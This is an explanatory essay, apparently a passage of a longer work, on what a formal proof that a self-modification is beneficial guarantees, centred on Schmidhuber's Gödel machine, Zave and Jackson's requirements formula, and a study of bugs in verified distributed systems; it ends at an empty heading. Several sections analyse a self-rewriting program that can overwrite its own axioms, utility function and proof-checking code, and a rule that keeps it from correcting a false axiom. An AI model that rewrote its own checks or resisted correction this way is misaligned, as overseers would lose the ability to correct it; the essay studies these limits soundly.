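# What a proof that a self-modification is beneficial guarantees

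## What it means to prove that a self-modification is an improvement

A self-modification is a change that a program makes to its own code, including the code that decides on later changes. Concrete algorithms for self-modification date back to the 1980s, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026). A program that can rewrite its own decision procedure can also damage it, and the damaged procedure then evaluates the next change. One remedy is to let the program replace part of its code only after it has proved, from a fixed set of assumptions, that the replacement is better than the current code. The best-known theoretical design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003).

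A proof derives a conclusion from assumptions, so anyone who relies on the conclusion also relies on the assumptions. For a program that rewrites itself, some of those assumptions are about mathematics, but most are about the world, the users and the hardware.

### The gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines a "gate" as any automatic procedure that must eventually accept or reject a proposed change. If p is the current program, q is the candidate, and J is a score of how good a program really is, then q is a strict improvement if J(q) > J(p). J may be a quantity that no computer can calculate, because how good a program is may depend on everything it will ever do.

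A proof gate accepts a self-modification only if it receives a proof that the modification is an improvement. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) models an agent that carries out a modification if and only if its formal calculus contains a proof that the modification raises utility. Most of today's self-improving coding agents accept changes based on test results instead. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a rewritten version of itself if that version runs and can still edit code, and uses benchmark scores to choose which versions to modify next.

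A gate can err by accepting a change that is not an improvement or by rejecting one that is. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate that always halts can avoid both errors on every candidate. Let the score be 1 for a program that outputs 1 and 0 for every other program, and let p be a program that outputs 0. Kleene's recursion theorem allows one to write a candidate q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. So q is an improvement on p exactly when the gate rejects it, and the gate errs either way. Moser and colleagues note that the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953). Their construction is useful because it explicitly produces a candidate on which the gate errs.

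The only mistake a proof gate with true axioms can make is to reject an improvement. It could accept this q only with a proof that q is better, but q would then output 0, making the proved statement false. True axioms can't prove a false statement, so no such proof exists, and the gate rejects q even though it is an improvement. The gate's guarantee therefore covers only the changes it accepts, and a rejection is not evidence that the change was bad.

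### Axioms, proofs and checkers

An axiom system consists of axioms, which are formal statements, and inference rules, which derive new statements from existing ones. A very small system for addition uses 0 for zero and s(x) for the number after x, so 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(s(0)). It has two axioms, x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y), and one rule, which allows replacing a term with an equal term.

A proof is a sequence of statements in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. In the small system, the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes three lines:

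1. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0), from the axiom x + s(y) = s(x + y).
2. s(0) + 0 = s(0), from the axiom x + 0 = x.
3. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)), by putting s(0) for s(0) + 0 in line 1.

A proof checker is a program that goes through such a sequence and accepts it if every line is justified in this way. Finding a proof may take luck or enormous computing power, but checking one is routine and doesn't depend on who or what found it. Lean, a system that mathematicians use to write and check formal proofs, has a far richer set of axioms and rules, but its core does the same job. The trusted core of any proof checker is called the kernel.

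*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that may rewrite its own tools and the way it searches for proofs. A problem counts as solved only when a trusted copy of Lean has checked the agent's proof from scratch. Lean checks the agent's mathematics but not whether its rewrites are beneficial, which is much harder to state formally.

An axiom system is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Suppose someone adds to the rules of addition the correct axiom that 0 comes after no number and then, by mistake, the axiom s(0) = 0. The system now proves both that 0 comes after 0 and that it does not. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a similar mistake in an axiom system about programs would allow a valid proof that any rewrite is an improvement. A proof checker would correctly accept that proof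 because each line follows the rules.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Suppose we add to ordinary arithmetic the axiom "the table stored in this file is in ascending order". If the table is actually out of order, the system proves a falsehood, but it can still be consistent because the idea of a sorted table contains no contradiction. Logicians also call a proof checker sound if it accepts only valid derivations. A checker that skipped every thousandth line would be unsound, even if nobody had yet given it an invalid proof long enough to expose the fault.

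The trusted base of a proof is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. When Lean accepts a theorem, the trusted base includes Lean's kernel, the compiler that turned the kernel into machine code, and the processor and memory the kernel ran on.

### Specifications and the world

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do, as distinct from what its users want. The specification for a table-lookup program might require that, given a table in ascending order and a key, the program return the key's position, or "absent" if the table does not contain the key. The user wants the right customer's telephone number, not a position in a table.

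The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the relation between the two a compact form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997):

W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition in the world that the customer wants to hold. S is the specification of the program. W stands for the domain assumptions, which describe how the world behaves whatever the program does. (Zave and Jackson write these as K, for knowledge.) The sign ⊢ means that R can be proved from W and S.

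The formula is one of five conditions that Zave and Jackson set for finished requirements work, which Jureta (2015) quotes in full in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. Two of them require proofs that R follows from W and S and that W and S are consistent with each other. A third restricts the form of S, which must not constrain the environment. The last two are that the customer accepts R as expressing all that he or she desires, and that each statement in W is true of the environment. Zave and Jackson ask only for validation of these two, meaning an informal check. They could hardly require proof, since no derivation can establish what a customer wants or how a piece of machinery behaves.

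*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift whose rising car is required to stop at a floor. The software can only switch the motor and read the sensors, so meeting the requirement depends on two assumptions about the equipment (W). The floor's sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. The specification (S) can therefore be to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on, which stops the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor, close enough to meet the requirement. If the brakes wear until the car travels 12 inches after the motor goes off, the software still satisfies S, but the car stops 3.75 inches too high. Satisfying S guarantees the requirement only if W is true.

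Jackson insists that the relation is an entailment and not an implication. The implication "if W and S, then R" would be one more claim about the world, which someone could assert without proof. The entailment requires that R follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment, and a proof establishes that it does. If an engineer forgets to write down the stopping distance, the derivation of R will fail and reveal the omission, but it may still succeed if she writes down the wrong distance.

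### A program that speeds up its own lookups

Suppose a program keeps a table of 1,000,000 customer records and finds each one by linear scan, comparing the customer number it needs with each entry in turn from the top. If every record is equally likely to be sought, a lookup takes about 500,000 comparisons on average. The program proposes to replace the scan with binary search, which looks at the middle entry first. If the number sought is larger, the search discards that entry and everything before it; if the number is smaller, it discards that entry and everything after it. It then repeats this with the remaining entries. At most 500,000 entries remain after one comparison, 250,000 after two and one after nineteen, so no lookup takes more than 20 comparisons.

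The gate allows the rewrite only if there is a proof of the target theorem, which states that switching now has higher utility than not switching. Utility is the formal measure by which the program ranks outcomes, in this case time saved on lookups. The proof must show that binary search gives the same answers as the scan and saves more time than the switch takes.

The argument that binary search gives the same answers as the scan depends on the table being sorted and having no duplicates. Binary search can discard half the table only because every entry before the middle one is smaller. If two records share a number, the scan returns the earlier one, but binary search may return either.

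Suppose that making the change takes as long as 10,000,000 comparisons. Each later lookup saves at least 499,980 comparisons on average, so by the 21st lookup the change has saved more time than it took. The proof therefore has to show that there will be at least 21 lookups, but not exactly how many. Schmidhuber likewise observes that proofs of this type have to show which of two utilities is higher, but not the value of either. His example is a subroutine made twice as fast, which over a long lifetime plainly saves more time than it takes to install the new version.

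All this is elementary, and a student could write out the proof in an afternoon. It nonetheless takes a good deal for granted:

- The table is in ascending order without duplicates, the requests are spread evenly over it, and at least 21 more of them will come.
- Speed is the goal. The measure gives no credit for anything else that the users might have valued in the old code.
- The arithmetic does not overflow. To find the middle of a stretch of table, the new code adds two positions and halves the sum. The proof treats that sum as an ordinary whole number, while a processor's integers have a largest value (real binary searches have failed at exactly this line).
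- Memory keeps its contents. An entry that the program stored as 70,412 is still 70,412 when the search arrives at it.
- The checker that passed the proof is sound.

The proof's axioms state that the table is sorted and describe how the processor behaves. The target theorem's definition of "higher utility" makes speed the goal. The soundness of the checker does not appear in the proof. None of these assumptions is a step that someone could find by reading the proof more carefully.

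### The guarantee and its premises

The items in the list generalise to any program that rewrites itself on the strength of a proof. When a checker has accepted a proof of the target theorem, the rewrite is an improvement provided that:

1. The world model is true. The world model is the set of axioms about how the environment responds to the program's outputs, and it plays the part of W in Zave and Jackson's formula.
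2. The utility function is the one wanted. The formal measure that defines "improvement" ranks outcomes as the people concerned would rank them.
3. The machine runs as modelled. The machine model is the formal description of how the program executes, from arithmetic through compiler and runtime to processor.
4. Hardware faults stay within the assumed limits. The fault model lays down which physical errors can occur and how often. In the simplest case, which is that of the lookup proof, it allows none.
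5. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

Consistency does not need to be listed separately, because true statements cannot contradict one another. Anyone who accepts ordinary mathematics and grants that the axioms about the world and the machine are true has already granted that the system is consistent. But consistent axioms can be false, as the axiom about the jumbled table showed, and a proof of consistency would not add support for any of the first four premises.

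## What the Gödel machine's optimality theorem says

The Gödel machine comes with a theorem that every rewrite it carries out is "globally optimal". The theorem assumes only that the utility function can be written formally and that the axiom system is consistent. It assumes none of the five premises above. Whether these assumptions are enough depends on how the machine decides to rewrite itself and on what Schmidhuber means by "globally optimal".

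### How the machine works

The hardware runs once, in cycles numbered from 1 to T, where T may be unknown. The state s is a string of bits that holds everything stored in the machine, including its programs, its data and any unfinished proof. Env is the state of the environment. In each cycle, a fixed rule computes the next s from the current s and Env. Within s, the substring *time* holds the number of the current cycle, x holds the latest input, y the latest output and p the software.

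The initial software has two parts that run side by side. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher tries short programs called proof techniques, each of which may produce a candidate rewrite, *switchprog*, and a proof that running it would be beneficial.

A proof technique can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One appends an axiom, and another applies an inference rule to two earlier theorems. If the rule does not apply to those theorems, the machine abandons the technique. These instructions cannot add an invalid step, so the design has no separate proof checker. Their code checks the steps instead, and premise 5 becomes the assumption that this code is correct.

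The instruction *check()* determines whether the machine acts on a proof. It tests whether the last theorem in the proof has the form of the target theorem, which compares two possible futures from some cycle t₁ onwards. If it does and enough time remains before t₁, *check()* changes a single bit, the *switchbit*, from 0 to 1. It then waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*. The timing matters because the proof is only about the machine at t₁. *Switchprog* may overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher and *check()* itself. The only parts of s it cannot overwrite are a few that belong to the hardware, such as the clock.

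Schmidhuber also describes a proof searcher that divides its running time among proof techniques according to a probability P it assigns each in advance. If some technique can find a proof in f steps, this searcher finds one in on the order of f/P steps. The factor 1/P does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but it can be enormous. In a language with ten instructions, a technique twenty instructions long may have P = 10⁻²⁰, which makes the factor 10²⁰.

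### The six groups of axioms

The initial software contains the axioms from which every proof starts. Schmidhuber sorts them into six groups, which correspond closely to the premises of the previous section:

| Axioms | What they state | Premise they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the state s changes from one cycle to the next | 3 and 4 |
| Reward | What instructions and outputs cost, and which inputs count as reward or punishment | 2 |
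| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | 1 |
| Uncertainty and string manipulation | Standard arithmetic, calculus, probability theory and rules for bit strings | None beyond ordinary mathematics |
| Initial state | What the memory contains at cycle 1, including the initial software | 3 |
| Utility | The overall goal | 2 |

The initial-state axioms describe the software that contains them. This is possible without circularity because a program can include instructions that print its own code.

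One of Schmidhuber's sample reward axioms reads, with the logical symbols put into words:

For all t₁ and t₂, if 1 ≤ t₁ < t₂ ≤ T and s₁₇:₁₈(t₂) = '11', then R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3.

Here s₁₇:₁₈ stands for bits 17 and 18 of the state, which only outside input can change, and R(t₁, t₂) is the total reward between cycles t₁ and t₂. Under the axiom, the machine receives a reward of 3 whenever those bits are 11.

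### The target theorem and Theorem 4.1

The utility axioms define what the machine is trying to maximise. Schmidhuber's typical choice, his equation 1, is the expected total reward from the current cycle to the end of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

The reward in cycle t is r(t), and E_μ is the expected value under the probability distribution μ, given the current state of the machine and the environment. The distribution μ describes how the environment responds. If μ is unknown, the axioms state only that it belongs to some set M of possible distributions.

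The target theorem, his equation 2, compares the utility of switching with the utility of not switching:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

The sign ⊕ means "with this change made". The left-hand side is the utility of the machine's state at t₁ with the *switchbit* set to 1, so that *switchprog* runs. The right-hand side is the utility with the *switchbit* set to 0, so that the old software continues.

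In Theorem 4.1, Schmidhuber assumes that u can be formalised and that the axiom system, A, is consistent. He concludes that whenever the machine runs a *switchprog* because it has proved the target theorem, running it has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later. This is his reply to the concern that a machine taking the first provable improvement is likely to settle for a mediocre one.

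The proof is short. If the *switchbit* stays at 0, the old software, including its proof searcher, keeps running. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore includes the value of every rewrite that the searcher would later find and carry out. If waiting for one of them were better than switching now, the inequality would be false. Schmidhuber concludes that, assuming A is consistent, the searcher could not have proved it.

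Such a proof can cover all the later alternatives together. Schmidhuber imagines a problem solver that begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward. No later program can recover the reward lost in a cycle of delay. A short proof that it is better to start pressing immediately therefore covers every *switchprog* the searcher might have found by waiting.

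### What "globally optimal" means

The theorem compares running *switchprog* with letting this particular searcher continue, not with running every possible program. An excellent rewrite adds nothing to the value of waiting if its proof is too long for the searcher to find within the machine's life. Schmidhuber notes that the theorem holds for whichever initial searcher the designer chooses. A bad searcher makes the standard easier to meet. If it would never find another rewrite, "globally optimal" means only "better than keeping the old software for ever".

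The target theorem does not require the searcher to prove that no other rewrite can be shown to be more useful in a reasonable time. Informal accounts, such as LessWrong's *Gödel machine* entry, tend to add this requirement. The program from the previous section, for example, could replace its linear scan with binary search now, even if its searcher would find a still faster method in an hour. If the new code keeps the searcher, the program can still install the faster method then, so switching now is better than waiting.

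Schmidhuber himself writes in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009) that the proof must have shown that it is useless to keep searching for even better rewrites. This claim, too, is stronger than the inequality, because the search may well continue in the new software, and whatever it finds counts towards the value of switching.

The theorem also sets no minimum for the gain, which may be as small as one comparison saved over the machine's lifetime. The gain is only in expected reward. Suppose the old software is certain to earn 1,000, while a rewrite has a 99% chance of earning 1,011 and a 1% chance of earning nothing. The rewrite's expected reward is 1,000.89, so the target theorem is true and the machine may accept a 1% risk of losing everything for an expected gain of 0.89. A machine with a single life cannot average its results over many attempts. Schmidhuber mentions that a designer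 could instead choose a utility function based on the worst case, which would rule out this rewrite.

He also offers a relaxed target theorem, equation 3, which replaces > with ≥. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse, and the corresponding version of Theorem 4.1 guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but a limited rewrite can send it out now and leave the route for later. The drawback is that the machine may make a rewrite that improves nothing.

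### Consistent axioms can be false

The last step of Schmidhuber's proof is that a consistent system could not prove a false inequality. A small example shows that it could.

Suppose a machine has two levers, presses one in each cycle and has 1,000 cycles left. Its current software always presses the left lever, which earns 1. The axioms include the sample reward axiom, by which an input of 11 earns 3, and state correctly that no input earns more. They also include an environment axiom that pressing the right lever always produces the input 11. This axiom is false because the right lever is broken and produces 00, which earns nothing.

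The candidate *switchprog* would replace all the software with a program that only presses the right lever. Assume for simplicity that the switch takes no time. The axioms imply that switching now earns 3 × 1,000 = 3,000. If the machine waits, it presses the left lever at least once more, earning 1, and earns at most 3 in each of the other 999 cycles, for a total of at most 2,998. Since 3,000 > 2,998, the target theorem has a valid proof, and the machine switches. It then earns nothing for the rest of its life, whereas even one more cycle of the old software would have earned 1.

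The axioms are nevertheless consistent. They would all be true of a machine that differed only in having a working right lever, and statements that are all true of one possible machine cannot contradict one another. So both assumptions of Theorem 4.1 hold, but its conclusion is false of the actual machine.

A's proof of the inequality guarantees that the inequality is true only if A is sound, at least for target theorems. Consistency would be enough if A could also disprove every false target theorem, because proving a false one would then produce a contradiction. The design does not ensure that A can do this, and the lever axioms cannot.

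The theorem holds if it is read more modestly, as a claim about utility in any world that fits the axioms. Schmidhuber's heading for it allows this reading, since it contains the words "Given u and A Encoded in p". The lever machine did make the best choice for a world with a working right lever. But on this reading, the theorem supports a claim about actual improvement only with the added premise that the axioms are true.

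### How observations become theorems

The machine can start proofs from the contents of its memory as well as from its axioms. An instruction called *state2theorem* reads part of the memory and adds its contents to the current proof as a theorem, without deriving them from anything. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls it at cycle 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9, and it adds the theorem s₆:₉(7775555) = '1001'. The time in the theorem is 5,555 cycles after the call because the instruction needs time to check the bits and read the clock.

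Schmidhuber's justification is that the computation so far has shown the theorem to be true. The instruction lets proofs use inputs from the environment. It also saves work, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

Some parts of the memory are hard to observe because reading them changes them. For example, the instruction pointer, which records where the machine is in its program, changes many times while the reading code runs. *State2theorem* therefore first checks whether the requested bits would change while it reads them, and does nothing if they would.

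A theorem obtained in this way is about the machine's memory, not about the world. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the theorem that the memory contains the number 20 is still true. Proving that the room is at 20 degrees also requires an environment axiom that connects the reading with the temperature, and that axiom may be false.

Observations can also make a consistent set of axioms inconsistent. Suppose the lever machine's new software had kept the proof searcher and the axioms. After the first press of the right lever, *state2theorem* could add the theorem that bits 17 and 18 are 00, while the environment axiom implies that they are 11. The contradiction would yield a valid proof of the target theorem for any *switchprog*, including one that erases the machine's software. Theorem 4.1 would no longer apply, but *check()* would still act on the proof.

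Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because a prediction with a probability below 1 can fail without contradicting anything. Such axioms can still be wrong. Suppose the environment axiom gives the right lever a 99% chance of producing 11 on each press, whatever happened before. A hundred failures in a row then have a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, but they do not contradict the axiom. The expected reward for the next press is still 2.97, so a machine that relies on this axiom keeps pressing the broken lever.

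### Changing the axioms or the utility function

Since *switchprog* may overwrite all of p, it can also replace the axioms and the utility function. As a safeguard, Schmidhuber requires the machine to first prove, from its current axioms, that the replacement is worthwhile according to its current utility function. For instance, the machine might shorten later proofs by adding theorems it has already derived to its axioms, which introduces no new assumptions.

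Schmidhuber says he was often asked whether the machine could switch to a "bogus" utility function that promises large rewards for nothing. The same rule prevents it from switching for those rewards, because the target theorem uses the present utility function, u, on both sides. If the present function gives idleness no points, switching to one that gives it a million points gains nothing as measured by the present function. The rule protects whatever utility function the designers installed, even if it was not the one they wanted.

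The rule can prevent the machine from correcting a false axiom. Suppose the lever machine has not yet touched the right lever, and someone offers it a rewrite that replaces its false environment axiom with the true one. With the true axiom, the machine would keep pressing the left lever and earn 1,000. According to the old axioms, it could earn almost 3,000 by keeping the false axiom and soon switching to the right lever. By those axioms, the correction would lose the machine nearly 2,000, so it cannot prove that the correction is worthwhile as long as they remain consistent.

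### Uncertain worlds and destructive later changes

Schmidhuber also replies to the objection that formal proof makes no sense in an uncertain world. He says that adding the standard axioms for probability and expected reward is enough to let the machine prove statements about expected values. He notes that machine learning researchers routinely prove results about methods for random environments.

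This answers the objection that a proof would require certainty about what will happen, but not the objection that the probabilities may be wrong. The axioms of probability theory determine how to calculate with probabilities, but the starting probabilities come from the environment axioms, which specify the set M.

A designer could make M very large, and Schmidhuber mentions the set of all computable distributions as an option. The machine could then learn from its inputs which members of M fit its surroundings. But it is hard to prove that a rewrite is beneficial under every distribution in a set this large. For almost any rewrite that changes the machine's behaviour, the set includes an environment that stops all rewards as soon as the new behaviour appears, where the rewrite is no improvement.

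The alternative is to weight the distributions and prove that the rewrite is better on average. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, for example, gives a low weight to environments that are hard to compute. The proof then depends on the weights, which the designer has to choose before the machine has observed anything.

Schmidhuber also explains what prevents later self-modifications from being destructive, given that the first one may rewrite the proof searcher. Any proof of the target theorem already covers the later changes that follow from the present one. The left-hand side of the theorem's inequality is the expected reward over the machine's whole remaining life, so it includes any loss the new software would cause by rewriting itself badly. If the new software were likely to ruin itself, the value of switching would be low and the inequality false. Schmidhuber describes this as all "meta-levels"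 collapsing into one.

Given true axioms, this is a good answer to the worry that later changes will undo the benefit of the first one. Schmidhuber's statement that a change must be useful "for all future self-changes" goes further than the theorem, because the inequality is about a total. If new software gains 500 at first and then makes a bad change that loses 100, it is still 400 ahead, and the target theorem holds. So the theorem does not guarantee that every later change is an improvement. *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), a survey of the history of AI, extends the claim of global optimality even to rewrites that destroy the proof searcher, after which no later change needs a proof.

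The answer also makes the proofs harder. If the new software contains a modified proof searcher, the old searcher has to establish which rewrites the new one will make and whether they will be beneficial. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, restricts the argument that these rewrites will be beneficial because the new searcher will have proved them so.

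### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published a conference paper on implementing the design, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, in 2011. Two years later, Steunebrink, then a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, said in an interview that a full Gödel machine was still "ongoing work" (Muehlhauser 2013, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*).

Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own variables and its call stack, the record of which procedures are in progress. Sleight divides execution into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gave a program on an average desktop computer about 50 million opportunities per second to examine itself. According to Steunebrink, a process could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine, the program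 that executes Sleight code.

The parts that provide the guarantee were unfinished. Steunebrink was still working on a formal description of how Sleight executes programs, which would supply the hardware axioms and be placed inside a program that Sleight runs. He also did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would work. They are usually designed for data that doesn't change, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove things about running code that includes the prover.

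Even in a finished version, the hardware axioms would have described a virtual machine. The software that implements the virtual machine and the processor that runs it would have been part of the trusted base.

Steunebrink doubted that anyone could simply program a Gödel machine, start it and wait. He expected that people would have to spend a lot of time interacting with such systems, testing and correcting them, as they do with children. He was working in parallel on a different architecture based on that assumption.

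Several later systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, use the name but do not prove that their rewrites are beneficial. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes two more, the Huxley Gödel Machine, which estimates how well a program's descendants will perform, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which lets agents and their evaluators evolve together. Theorem 4.1 does not apply to the rewrites these systems accept, because they do not prove a target theorem.

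### Carrying the theorem over to introspective programs

The same 2026 paper applies Theorem 4.1 to a different kind of program, one that can reconstruct its own source code, simulate itself for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and output a modified version of itself. Zhang and colleagues call this an introspective self-improvement program and use Kleene's recursion theorem to show that such programs exist.

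They replace two of its parts to connect it with the Gödel machine. A proof searcher now generates the modifications, and the evaluator accepts one only if the simulated run contains a valid proof of the target theorem. They then show that such a program and a Gödel machine with the same axioms and utility function make the same rewrites in the same order. From this they infer that the program's rewrites are also globally optimal.

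The argument needs several assumptions:

- The program recovers its own source code exactly.
- The simulation reproduces the hardware faithfully, cycle by cycle, and receives the same inputs as the real machine.
- Someone outside the program supplies the axioms and the utility function.
- The axioms are consistent.

Zhang and colleagues write that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison". This step fails for the lever machine, so their version of the theorem depends on true axioms as much as the original does. They also point out that the program can rewrite the memory that holds the text of its axioms. Only the requirement of a proof protects that text, and the program can also rewrite the code that enforces this requirement.

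Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues say that an introspective self-improver inevitably "forfeits global optimality" and approaches it only as the simulation gets longer. This does not contradict the optimality result, because the remark comes from a discussion of evaluators that judge a limited stretch of simulated behaviour, while the result is about an evaluator that checks proofs.

The result does not cover any existing language model. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models can fully inspect themselves in the sense the proofs require, and they note that a model cannot access all of its parameters while it runs.

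## The assumption that the world model is true

Any world model, including the Gödel machine's environment axioms, can be treated as a set M of possible environments. Each environment fixes the probability of every response to every sequence of outputs.

A proof that relies on M shows that the rewrite is an improvement in every environment in M. The assumption that the world model is true means that the actual environment is in M.

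### Wide and narrow models

Suppose the program that looks up customer records has installed binary search, and each search takes 20 comparisons. It now proposes to keep recent answers in a cache, a small store that it checks first. Checking the cache takes 4 comparisons, and the program runs the full search only if the answer isn't there. If a share q of requests repeat recent ones, a lookup takes 4 + 20(1 − q) comparisons on average. The cache therefore saves 20q − 4 comparisons per lookup, so it reduces the work only if q is above 0.2.

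| World model M | Smallest saving in M | Is a gain provable? | What happens if q is really 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q is 0.5 | 6 | Yes | The program installs the cache and loses 2 comparisons per lookup |
| q is between 0.3 and 0.7 | 2 | Yes | The same |
| q is anywhere from 0 to 1 | −4 | No | The program keeps its old code |

Adding environments to M can only lower the smallest saving, so a wider model never makes more improvements provable and usually makes fewer. Removing environments can make more improvements provable, but it also increases the chance that the actual environment is not in M. A designer who knows nothing about q can't prove anything useful about the cache. Information about q has to come from watching the requests, and it may be wrong.

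### How much error a proof can tolerate

A rewrite can still be beneficial when the model behind its proof is false. If q is really 0.25, both narrower models exclude the true value, but the cache still saves one comparison per lookup. We can calculate how wrong a model can be before the proof stops guaranteeing a gain.

Call a complete record of what happens from the switch to the end of the machine's life a history. Suppose the utility of every history lies between a and a + R, so that R is the range of utility. Under each program, the model gives one probability distribution over histories, P, and the world has another, Q. The total variation distance between them is

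d = ½ Σ |P(h) − Q(h)|,

where the sum runs over all histories h. This is also the largest amount by which P and Q disagree about the probability of any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no history is possible under both.

Let d₀ be this distance under the old program and d₁ the distance under the new one. The bound follows in four steps:

1. P and Q have a probability mass of 1 − d in common, which contributes the same amount to expected utility under both.
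2. The remaining mass d contributes at least d × a and at most d × (a + R) under either distribution. So the modelled and true expected utilities differ by at most R × d.
3. The new program's true expected utility is therefore at least its modelled value minus R × d₁, and the old program's is at most its modelled value plus R × d₀.
4. Subtracting the second from the first gives: true gain ≥ proven gain − R(d₀ + d₁).

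If utility ranges over 100 points and the proven gain is 1, then d₀ + d₁ must be below 0.01 for the proof to guarantee any gain.

No better bound is possible without further information. Suppose a program either succeeds, which is worth 100 points, or fails, which is worth nothing. The model gives the old program a 50% chance of success and the new one 51%, while the true figures are 50.6% and 50.4%. Both distances are 0.006, and the rewrite loses 0.2 points, exactly as much as the formula allows. The outcome is often better because the model makes the same mistake about both programs. If it overstates both chances of success by ten percentage points, the true gain is still 1 point, although the formula allows a loss of 19.

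Small errors in the world model accumulate over a long life. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar calculation for proofs of safety. If a policy provably meets a requirement for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the policy meets the requirement in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, that is about 90%. By the same reasoning, d₀ and d₁ can each be as large as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even if ε is one in a million, both can reach 0.005 after about 5,000 steps, which take five seconds for a program that makes a thousand decisions a second. The proven gain of 1 then no longer guarantees any real gain.

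The bound replaces the premise that the model is exactly true with the weaker premise that its error is small enough. That is still a premise about the world, since d₀ and d₁ are facts about the world that someone has to estimate.

### Three ways a model fails

The model of the cache describes how often requests repeat, but it has no variable for changes to records. If a customer gets a new telephone number, the cache keeps returning the old one. Leaving changes out of the model has the same effect as assuming that records never change, even though nobody wrote that assumption down.

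The world model can include the right variable but wrongly assume that it stays within a certain range. For example, the designer may have counted requests for a month, found that about half were repeats, and concluded that q, the share of repeats, always lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Then the annual invoices go out, every customer calls once, and q falls to 0.1.

**Changing the program can change its environment.** Suppose most of the repeats occur because the customers' software resends any request that doesn't get a quick answer. The cache speeds up the answers, the resending stops, and q falls to 0.1. The designer's count was accurate and would have stayed accurate if the program had kept its old code.

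The last failure is a particular problem for self-modification because nobody has run the new program yet. Records of the old program in operation are evidence about d₀, but any estimate of d₁ assumes that the environment will treat the new program like the old one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without an accident while it is a novelty. That record may not continue if human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. Searching through many candidate rewrites adds another difficulty, because the search tends to find those whose benefits the model overestimates.

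### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence on how often such assumptions fail in real software comes from a study of systems that several servers run together. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes whose developers had published machine-checked proofs of correctness:

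| System | What it does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Keeps copies of a program in step on several servers, using the MultiPaxos protocol | 34,000 lines |
| Verdi | Does the same with the Raft protocol | 54,000 lines |
| Chapar | Stores data on several servers and preserves the order of cause and effect | 20,000 lines |

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, listed the assumptions and tried to break them. They wrote a tool that imitated unreliable networks and disks, for example by duplicating packets or interrupting a write halfway. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also looked for bugs known from unverified systems. Their study left out the operating system, the hardware and the core of the proof checkers.

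They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the interface code, the unverified layer that the verified part uses to reach the network and the disk. Verdi had eight of these and Chapar three, while IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none. Nine of the 11 could crash or hang a server. Several came from assumptions about the environment that sound harmless: that a network read returns a whole request, that a crash never leaves a disk write half finished, or that a message can be any size.

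Two bugs were in specifications. One was in an example client for Chapar, which contained a check that could never fail. The other was in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the code that filters out repeated requests, and the system still passed verification. The developers did not consider this a bug, because they did not understand the specified property to include that requirement.

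The last three bugs were in the verification tools. One caused IronFleet's build tool to report success when the theorem prover had crashed. The fault was in the code that read the prover's messages, outside the part that checks proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues also searched specifically for mistakes in how the systems implemented their protocols, and found none in more than eight months. For comparison, they sampled 555 bug reports from one year of four widely used unverified systems and found twelve protocol bugs, including at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more features and users. But these protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so finding no such bugs in the verified parts is good evidence that the proofs worked as intended.

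### The duplicate packet

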